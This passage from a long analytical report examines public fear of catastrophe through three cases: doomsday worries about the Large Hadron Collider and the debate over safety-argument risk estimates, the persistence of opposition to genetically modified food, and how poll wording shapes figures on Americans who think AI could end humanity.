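Even 14 percent may overstate the fear, because the question was prompted and some people will agree to almost any catastrophe a pollster suggests. StatsChat's *Survey respondents say the darndest things* (2012) discusses an Ipsos poll in which nearly 15 percent of people worldwide expected the world to end in their lifetime, and 10 percent thought the Mayan calendar might mean it would end that year. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but UMR may have measured a general readiness to expect catastrophe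 as much as any fear of colliders.

Other figures are much higher and much less reliable. Larsen cites a BBC poll in which 66 percent thought the LHC too dangerous to switch on and an AOL poll in which 61 percent agreed, but she takes both from a popular book and does not say who responded. They may well have been website polls that anyone could join. *The Guardian* ran a poll of that kind, which asked readers to choose between a Higgs boson, the particle CERN hoped to find, and a black hole that swallows the planet. When Morgan wrote about the poll in *A Nation of Doomsayers*, the black hole had 25 to 30 percent of the votes, some of which were surely jokes. An online petition against the LHC had a goal of 5,000 signatures and got about 1,400.

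The polling is therefore limited to one respectable survey in one small country, with one question about the danger. Nobody seems to have repeated it, so there is no way to tell whether worry rose or fell once the collider was running.

### The safety case

CERN's main argument was that collisions like the LHC's already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, some with more energy than an LHC collision. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the universe repeats the LHC's entire planned programme more than ten trillion times every second. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would have noticed. CERN made the same argument to the public about vacuum bubbles and about magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might make protons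 decay.

This argument has a loophole. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this case in 2008 with three arguments. First, several physical theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it should keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, even if black holes neither evaporated nor kept their charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap the ones that cosmic rays make. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long before they reached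 the ages that astronomers observe.

### How small a chance is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the science was probably right but that physicists had reassured the public badly. Three theorists at CERN had used the observed rate of exploding stars to show that RHIC's chance of creating a killer strangelet was below two in 100 million over ten years. The Brookhaven reviewers had calculated their own limits from the survival of the Moon. In the first version of their review, they wrote that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

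Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive to get expected deaths. A limit of two in 100 million gives 120, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, by then revised to one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a risk with the same expected death toll was at least as bad. He also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. The same standard applied to all of humanity would require a risk below about one in a thousand trillion per year.

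These figures were upper limits, not estimates. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and would be if current theory was correct. He objected to physicists treating the limits as reassuring on their own.

The Brookhaven group responded by withdrawing the comforting phrases. In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues declined to set an acceptable level of risk and relied on theory. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to grow, the lumps were negatively charged, and the collider could make them. The group thought all four conditions unlikely. They also pointed out that if critics arguing from the worst case may assume any physics they like, no observation can rule out a disaster. Alvaro De Rujula, one of the CERN theorists, instead told *New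 Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

The Brookhaven reply is much better than De Rujula's, because Kent had not challenged the theoretical arguments. De Rujula's reply is hard to defend, because insurers and safety regulators routinely compare risks by multiplying a loss by its probability.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent noted that scientists normally ignore an idea with a one percent chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the mistake could end the world. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned this worry into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X stand for the disaster and A for the safety argument being sound.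 A safety report can only supply P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

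The table repeats this example and then varies the numbers.

| Report's figure, P(X\|A) | Chance of a flaw, P(not A) | Chance of disaster if flawed, P(X\|not A) | Overall chance, P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | About 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

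A proof that disaster is impossible is barely more reassuring than an estimate of one in a billion, because the proof is just as likely to be flawed. When the estimated risk is one in ten, allowing for the chance of a flaw doesn't noticeably change the figure.

Ord and colleagues had reasons for taking flaws seriously. A study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The CERN theorists' strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. The calculation did contain a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* five years after RHIC started running. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival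 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, but Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their argument contained a fundamental error.

Ord and colleagues imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified such a low probability, and concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as final.

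This last probability is the weak point in their argument. A mistake in a proof of safety usually leaves the machine as safe as it was. An error in the estimated age of a white dwarf, for instance, does not make a black hole that could destroy the planet any more possible. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, as in the table's third row, the correction almost disappears. Ord and colleagues admitted that they had little idea what this probability should be. They also praised Giddings and Mangano for using several lines of argument, since a disaster would require all of them to fail.

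The formula casts more doubt on very small probabilities quoted with confidence. Mangano, also one of CERN's safety reviewers, once spoke of odds below one in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that.

### Talking about tiny chances

A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. In a related problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", anyone could demand anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to treat small chances of enormous losses, considers this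 objection irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Experts have not treated such chances consistently. In an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million. The interview caused no controversy. Kent asked Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, about the figure, and Bethe thought Compton had made it up on the spot.

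Physicists also dislike calling anything impossible. In 1999 *The Sunday Times* quoted the physicist John Nelson as saying that a disaster at RHIC was "astonishingly unlikely", but that he could not prove it would not happen. (Nelson later said the newspaper had misquoted him.) Kapusta doubted that such words would comfort a worried reader, but he ended his own article with a similar statement about the LHC. In *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*, Dacey (2010) asked CERN's John Ellis whether physicists should just tell the media that there was no chance. Ellis replied that he was a scientist and that "we deal in probabilities".

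The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. Most of the New Zealanders who followed the story were unconcerned and a few were very concerned, which would fit that pattern, but UMR did not ask anyone what they thought the odds of a disaster were.

### Why no movement formed

Almost all the experts agreed that the collider was safe. Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried. Before the start-up, leading British scientists answered the public's questions in the Science Media Centre's *experts comment on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN*. The first question was whether CERN would blow up the world, and the answer was "No!" Critics such as Kent and Ord questioned the reasoning about risk but did not claim that the machine was dangerous. The best evidence that agreement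 calmed people comes from Brookhaven, where, according to Larsen, concern faded after the safety reports and before the first collision. However, Larsen cites no survey, and the press may have lost interest. Agreement among scientists cannot be enough by itself, because it has not ended the fear of genetically modified food.

The LHC also had a start date, which passed without disaster. This would explain why the story disappeared from the front pages, but it is a poorer explanation for any decline in belief, because no particles collided that day and a careful believer had no reason to relax. In late 2008 the sociologist Robert Bartholomew, whom The Society Pages (2008) quotes from *USA Today*, expected the number of believers to grow in the short term for this reason. The helium leak might also have looked like a sign of worse to come, as the accident at Three Mile Island had. Neither the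 delay before collisions nor the leak seems to have produced a movement. Dacey half expected protesters at Ellis's talk in February 2010, three months after collisions began, but none came. Their absence from one lecture is weak evidence against Bartholomew's forecast.

The public may have stayed quiet partly because the collider was remote from daily life. It made nothing that people ate or bought, so a worried person had nothing to boycott and no regular reminder of the danger. UMR found that New Zealanders had paid closer attention to the shooting of two police officers and to a political funding scandal than to the collider. This suggests the collider was not a priority even in the month it started up. The finding does not show that remoteness was the cause, since the shooting did not affect most people's daily lives either.

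Many people ridiculed the fears. Cox told the *Radio Times* that the doomsday stories were "conspiracy theory rubbish" and used an obscenity for anyone who believed them. Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, collected readers' comments on the Hawaii lawsuit, including "totally off the wall", and argued that the commenters knew nothing about the risk and were reacting to how silly it sounded. It also suggested that academics may avoid certain subjects for fear of being laughed at. Nobody measured whether the mockery changed any minds or kept anyone quiet, but it did not silence the most committed. Years later, conspiracy websites were still accusing CERN of opening portals to other dimensions, and CERN had to answer a rumour that the world would end on 23 September 2015.

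A campaign may also have had few people to recruit, if only about one adult in 25 was very concerned at the height of the publicity. The one organised group that tried to campaign, Citizens Against The Large Hadron Collider (LHC Awareness, 2008), existed to take legal action, so it had little to do once the courts had rejected such cases and the collider was running.

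## Why did fear of genetically modified food persist despite scientific agreement?

Unlike the collider's critics, opponents of genetically modified food built a movement, which has lasted about thirty years and changed European law. Developers alter a plant's DNA directly, often by inserting a gene from another species, and farmers have grown the resulting crops on a large scale since 1996. The US National Academies of Sciences found no persuasive evidence in 2016 that these crops harm health or the environment, as Collins reported in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* Large parts of the public remain unconvinced that the crops are safe.

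### How wide is the gap?

According to 2015 results in Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food*, only 37 percent of American adults thought genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, while 57 percent thought it was unsafe. Pew also surveyed 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, of whom 88 percent thought it was safe and 11 percent thought it was unsafe, according to beSpacific's *How Different Groups Think about Scientific Issues*. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) point out in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* that this 51-point gap was the widest on any issue Pew tested, including climate change and human evolution. The association's members work in every field, so the 88 percent figure does not measure agreement among food safety specialists.

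Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about the safety of genetically modified food. Education made more difference, and people with a postgraduate degree were the only educational group in which a majority thought the food was safe. But 67 percent of the public, including most people with a postgraduate degree, believed that scientists do not clearly understand its health effects. Many people evidently did not know they disagreed with a scientific consensus.

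Later American polls give no sign that the gap has closed. Pew Research Center found that the share who thought modified food was worse for health than other food rose ten points between 2016 and 2018, to 49 percent. It was 51 percent in October 2019, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy, 59% know very little* (2020). The newest figures come from Balagtas and Bryant (2025), who pooled answers to a monthly online Purdue University survey from March 2022 to November 2025 in *Consumer Food Insights*. Forty percent of people in households on federal food aid agreed that modified food is safe, as did 35 percent of other respondents. These figures are not strictly comparable with Pew's, because people who did not agree that the food is safe did not necessarily think it was dangerous.

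Some of these answers probably do not reflect real opinions. In the Purdue data, 43 percent of people on food aid and 24 percent of the rest agreed that food with deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe to eat. Deoxyribonucleic acid is DNA, which is in nearly all food. But opinion leans against modified food even when people can say they do not know enough to judge. In 20 countries and territories surveyed in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48 percent called the food unsafe, 13 percent called it safe, and 37 percent said they did not know enough, according to Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020).

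In Europe, the fear is widespread, but few people mention it unprompted. When interviewers for the European Commission's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) asked 26,370 people to name their worries about food in their own words, 6 percent mentioned modified organisms or biotechnology. Asked to pick their main concerns from a list of topics they had heard of, 25 percent chose modified ingredients, which ranked ninth of 15, well behind pesticide residues and microplastics. *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019), published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, welcomed that year's figure of 27 percent. GMWatch, which campaigns against modified food, rejected an industry website's claim that concern had more than halved since 2010. It was right to be wary, because the 2010 interviewers had asked how worried people were about each hazard in turn, which draws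 far more expressions of worry than asking them to pick their main concerns.

### Opposition whatever the benefits

In 2013 Scott, Inbar and Rozin recruited 1,022 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. They asked participants whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". After the researchers excluded 56 people who gave contradictory answers, 515 of the remaining 803, or 64 percent, were opponents. Of these, 366 wanted a ban regardless of consequences. These "absolutists", as the researchers call them, made up 71 percent of opponents and 46 percent of the remaining sample.

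Absolutism was even more common in Europe. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from three countries. The slides for a 2019 talk by the same researchers, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, give the full breakdown.

| Country | Do not oppose it | Oppose it, depending on consequences | Oppose it whatever the consequences | Absolutists as a share of opponents |
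|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

If these people mean what they say, no safety study could change their minds, but there are reasons to doubt that all of them do. The question covered animals as well as plants, which probably raised opposition, and people can take an absolute position in a survey without having to act on it. In the 2013 study, 72 percent of participants were equally absolute in opposing fishing that kills dolphins. Only 35 percent of the Americans who told Pew that genetically modified food was unsafe said they always looked for it on labels.

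Another objection is that absolutists may be thinking about harm after all. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the American data and calculated that perceived harm predicted absolutists' moral judgments 30 times better than disgust did. Scott's team disputed the calculation. Still, someone who is sure that modified food is dangerous may struggle to imagine a version with minor risks, and so answer that it should be banned. That person could in principle change their mind about the danger.

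Disgust is the most contested part of the 2013 study. Participants read about people eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted in general, which suggests that disgust may be partly a cause of their opposition, not only a result. Other psychologists have since argued that the scale measured the wrong thing and that people mostly feel worry and suspicion about modified food. In three of the four stories, participants were more disgusted when the eater did not know that the food was modified. Scott and colleagues suspected that participants were reacting to deception by the seller, which would mean they objected to the dishonesty as much as to the food.

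### Confidence without knowledge

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it. They then tested participants' general science knowledge with true-or-false statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA", giving more points for correct answers when participants were more confident. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the test but rated their own understanding higher. The researchers found similar results in representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, and also for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering, but not for climate change.

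Overconfidence could help a mistaken fear persist, because people who already feel well informed have little reason to seek out or accept a correction. The study cannot show this, because it measured everything at once. Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, a reply published by GMWatch, questioned whether the evidence justified treating opponents as ignorant extremists. The quiz was a narrow test. Only five of its items concerned genetics, and someone who fails all five may still have a coherent objection to patents on seeds. Ignorance also explains only part of the opposition. In Pew's 2015 results, Americans who knew more about science split almost evenly, with 48 percent calling the food safe and 47 percent calling it unsafe.

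### Does it help to tell people that scientists agree?

Consensus messages state what share of experts agree, in order to correct people who wrongly think that scientists are divided. John Kerr and Marc Wilson found in 2018 that changes in perceived agreement shifted beliefs about both genetically modified food and climate change. But Asheley Landrum, William Hallman and Kathleen Hall Jamieson did not reproduce that success when they tested expert statements about modified food in a 2019 paper.

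Messages about scientific consensus seem to work, but weakly. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. People who saw a consensus message gave higher estimates of scientific agreement, by about 0.55 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about the facts shifted by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 55th percentile of those who had not seen the message. Most people evidently updated their view of what scientists believe without coming to believe it themselves.

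The same team had more success in 2021, in three experiments with over 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. Some participants first learned why scientific agreement is valuable and how to recognise it, then read a news article about that agreement. For genetically modified food, this corrected more misperceptions than the article alone. In a 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues reported that opponents responded specifically to answers to their moral objections. This fits their view that the opposition is moral, but fits less well with the idea that absolutists cannot be persuaded. Neither result shows how long the change lasts once people hear from campaigners again.

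### Mad cows and lost trust

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The first large shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe that autumn. Officials said the soybeans were safe too, but many Europeans had just learned that officials could be badly wrong about food.

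The timing supports this explanation better than the geography does. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food*, a four-country study, reports that the French resisted eight kinds of modified product more strongly than the British did. In Austria, more than a fifth of the electorate signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before the country found its first case of BSE. Distrust does not seem to sustain the fear today either. About 70 percent of EU citizens now trust national authorities on food risks. In the Commission's survey, 6 percent of those who trust EU institutions on food risks mentioned modified organisms unprompted, compared with 8 percent of those who do not. BSE may have helped start the fear in some countries, but it does little to explain why the fear has lasted.

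### Who benefits?

The first modified crops tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects, which helped farmers and seed companies, but shoppers got food that looked, tasted and cost about the same. People who see no benefit in a technology tend to see more risk in it (the affect heuristic), so these crops were a poor introduction to genetic modification. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) lists among opponents' main arguments the claim that the crops serve only the interests of multinational firms.

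A few genetically modified products did offer buyers a clear benefit. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well until publicity turned hostile in 1998 and 1999. Diabetics have injected insulin made by modified bacteria since the 1980s with hardly any protest. These cases suggest that people will accept genetic modification when they can see what they gain.

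Benefits seem to matter much less once people have taken sides. Campaigners have fought "golden rice", which scientists modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency among poor children. In a national survey of American consumers, describing health and environmental benefits did not soften resistance to gene-edited food, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Do consumers accept gene-edited foods?* (2023). French respondents in the four-country comparison resisted a rice meant to relieve hay fever more than respondents in the other three countries did. A visible benefit in 1996 might have prevented some of the opposition, but benefits introduced later do not seem to reverse it.

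### Nature, campaigns and labels

*Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that a strong preference for natural food is associated with hostility to modified crops, as Sjöberg's work on tampering with nature would predict. According to an abstract that Neuroscience News reproduces in *Confronting 'Yucky' Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods*, this preference was present in both the United States and Europe before modified food existed, so campaigners did not have to create it. Because both places had it, the preference can't explain why their laws ended up so different.

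Organised groups explain that difference better. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned hard in Europe in the late 1990s, and the nickname "Frankenfood" spread along with their campaigns. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai told British television viewers that rats fed modified potatoes had suffered stunted growth. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the work badly flawed, but by the end of 1999 the main British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own brands. From then on, European shoppers had few chances to eat modified food and see that it did them no harm.

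Vermont briefly required labels on genetically modified food in 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes there with those elsewhere in the United States and estimated that opposition fell by 19 percent after the labels appeared. This is the best test of whether labels frighten customers, as people in the food industry often feared. People may worry less when they feel they have a choice. One small state is not conclusive, but the finding is evidence against the idea that labels alone sustain the fear. Labels may have mattered more in Europe because campaigners could use them to identify which products and shops to target.

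### How fear became law

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 until May 2004, when it ended the moratorium by allowing imports of a modified sweetcorn. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

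Stricter rules replaced the moratorium, and they are hardest on the products that shoppers would notice. Food sellers must label any ingredient with more than 0.9 percent modified material, and must label oil from modified soybeans even if no laboratory could detect the difference. Meat and milk from animals that ate modified feed need no label, although European farmers import large quantities of it.

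Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farming policy. They could therefore ban a crop that the EU's own food safety authority had cleared, without having to dispute its safety. More than half of them banned cultivation in all or part of their territory, and only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, still grows commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain. Public fear contributed to the bans, but so did the economic interest that organic farmers and some conventional ones had in keeping the crops out.

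The EU is now relaxing its rules for gene editing, a newer method that changes DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fall under the same law as older modified crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Sellers would have to label the seeds but not the food. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller would stay under the old law. The new rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so in 2026 the old law still covers every edited crop.

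Only 37 percent of EU citizens in the Commission's 2025 survey had heard of new biotechnology such as gene editing in food production, and 9 percent picked it as a main concern. Politicians are relaxing the law on these newer techniques, which few voters are following, while leaving the rules on older modified crops largely unchanged.

### The ruin argument

One argument against modified crops does resemble an extinction warning. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) set out a rule for dangers that could spread across the planet and cause irreversible ruin, "such as the extinction of human beings". Under this rule, anyone who wants to take such a risk must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and his colleagues concluded that governments should place "severe limits" on modified organisms.

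Part of their case is mathematical. If each exposure to a danger carries a chance p of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after n of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is 1 percent after a hundred exposures, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Having survived so far is weak evidence of safety, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Taleb and colleagues also treat the loss as infinite because it is permanent. On that assumption, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

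They then argue that modified crops belong in this category and nuclear power mostly does not. A reactor accident damages one region, but a modified plant can breed with wild relatives and spread too far to be recalled. A few crops also feed much of the world, and in 2014 almost 90 percent of American maize was modified. Traditional breeders made small changes in particular places, where a harmful variety would die out, whereas genetic engineers make larger changes and farmers plant the new crops across whole continents within a few years.

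Treating catastrophe as an infinite loss counts against giving up modified crops as well as growing them. A fungus or a change in climate might destroy the world's staple crops, and genetic engineering might be what saves them. That chance is small but not zero, and the rule counts any chance above zero, so it would forbid both choices. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the appeal to famine as a "red herring", since hunger today comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy. This is a fair answer about present hunger, but it does not show that the chance of a future catastrophe without the technology is zero, as their mathematics would require.

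The formula also assumes that every exposure carries the same independent risk. But if we are unsure whether modified maize can wreck an ecosystem at all, each harmless harvest is some evidence that it cannot, and the estimated risk from the next harvest falls. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and halved with each harvest, the total would never exceed two in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues could reply that each new modification brings a new risk, though how far that is true depends on biology.

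"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" is weakest where it dismisses biologists. It argues that a risk expert no more needs to be a biologist than an expert on roulette odds needs to be a carpenter. But a probabilist can calculate those odds only by assuming that the wheel is fair, and a carpenter might be the person to check. Judging whether a modified gene would spread through wild plants, and whether it would harm them, likewise requires knowledge of plants. Most maize, for example, survives poorly without farmers. Breeders have also used radiation and chemicals to create thousands of crop varieties with random mutations, which farmers grow widely under ordinary rules. The paper's argument against large, untested changes would seem to apply to those varieties as well.

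Taleb and colleagues are right that evidence of a global disaster could come too late to be useful, and that a long record of safety cannot rule out a rare catastrophe. Their argument would be much stronger for a technology that had a credible way of causing ruin. They show that harm from modified crops could spread, but they do not describe how it would kill everyone.

### Why this fear lasted

The argument appeared ten years after the moratorium ended, so it cannot have created the movement or its early legal victories. Experts rejected the more ordinary health fears about as firmly as those about the collider. But shoppers could refuse modified food every week, while people worried about a black hole had no product to boycott. Many opponents also thought genetic engineering was wrong in itself, so they kept objecting when the safety evidence went against them. Established organisations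 turned their objection into demands that supermarkets and governments could meet.

One case cannot show which of these conditions was essential, but it does show that a warning can last for decades and shape the law even when experts don't support it and most people rarely think about it. Once the rules were in place, governments risked reviving the opposition if they relaxed them and risked very little if they left them alone.

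## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Pollsters have asked about AI and human extinction repeatedly since 2023, though they paid little attention to the earlier fear that a collider would destroy the Earth. Their figures for Americans range from 4 percent to more than 70 percent, mostly because the questions differ. When the polling company YouGov asks Americans whether they are concerned that AI will end the human race, a little under half say yes, and that share was almost the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023. Far fewer people mention AI when they have to name the danger themselves.

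Two of the lowest figures come from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that often runs polls. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked Britons to name causes without a list. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of American voters for The Argument, an online magazine.

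Two of the higher figures come from YouGov (2026) and a poll YouGov ran for Yahoo. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by the London firm Public First for *Politico*. The highest figure in the table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

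| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Elsey and Moss | 2,444 US adults | The single likeliest cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
| July–August 2024 | Elsey and Moss | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" within a century | 9% wrote AI |
| May–June 2026 | Jain, for The Argument | 3,008 US registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
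| March–April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | US adults | How likely AI is to end humanity | 53% likely |
| September 2026 | *Politico* and Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
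| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### When AI is on the list

Elsey and Moss gave their British respondents three blank spaces for answers. Fifty-eight percent mentioned climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 percent pandemics. Respondents mentioned asteroids and other dangers from space almost three times as often as AI. A year earlier, YouGov had asked Britons a similar question but had them choose up to three causes from a list, and 17 percent chose AI (*There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*, 2023).

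The list probably helped AI by more than those eight points. Nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's picked about two on average, so most dangers scored lower in YouGov's poll. Climate change, for example, was 20 points lower. AI scored almost twice as high. (Nuclear war also did better on the list, but Elsey and Moss had counted people who simply wrote "war" in a separate category.)

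Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. People may not think of AI as a way for humanity to end until they see it listed, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, and feel free to choose it once a pollster lists it. YouGov also polled just after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement had been in the news, which may have affected the answers.

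News changes how people answer list questions. Early in 2022, 43 percent of Britons picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61 percent did. People can also pick a cause less often because another has become more frightening, even if they fear the first as much as before.

The 4 percent figure has the same weakness to a greater degree, because respondents could choose only one cause. In the same month, 44 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity, but nuclear war is even likelier, would choose nuclear war when allowed only one answer. A sceptic who quotes the 4 percent as the share of Americans who believe in the danger is misreading it.

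### "Could", "will" and "likely"

Quinnipiac's 73 percent and YouGov's 45 percent both measure concern, and the polls were only six months apart, but Quinnipiac's wording was easier to agree with. A technology can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities. Ruth, the voter who gave extinction from AI one chance in a hundred, could still agree that AI might threaten human survival.

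The answer options also matter. YouGov's respondents could tick "not sure", and 18 percent did. Quinnipiac's figures leave only about 2 percent who were neither concerned nor unconcerned. Excluding the undecided raises YouGov's figure to 54 percent and Quinnipiac's to 74 percent, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. Survey methods may explain some of the remaining gap. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used live interviewers to telephone random numbers for a national survey in May, whereas members of YouGov's panel fill in a form online. Timing may also contribute, because Quinnipiac polled after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents.

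A headline figure also depends on which answers the pollster counts. In the *Politico* poll, 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. The same answers could support a headline that 17, 37 or 63 percent of Americans fear destruction by AI. "Moderate" is especially hard to interpret, because some people would use it for a one in three chance and others for a one in a hundred chance, given how terrible the outcome would be.

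Asking whether the end of humanity is "likely" is no more precise. Almost twice as many people called it likely in the Yahoo poll as in The Argument's poll eight months later, a gap of 26 points. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large in surveys of this size, and YouGov's own measure of concern barely moved over roughly the same period. The difference probably comes mostly from the questions and from who answered them, since The Argument surveyed only registered voters.

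Time limits have a large effect on people's answers. Elsey and Moss found that 9 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22 percent in the next fifty. YouGov's question, also from April 2023, set no time limit, so the 44 percent it reported could have been thinking of the distant future. The answer scales also differed. YouGov's total included people who chose "somewhat likely", while Elsey and Moss left out those who thought extinction only slightly likely.

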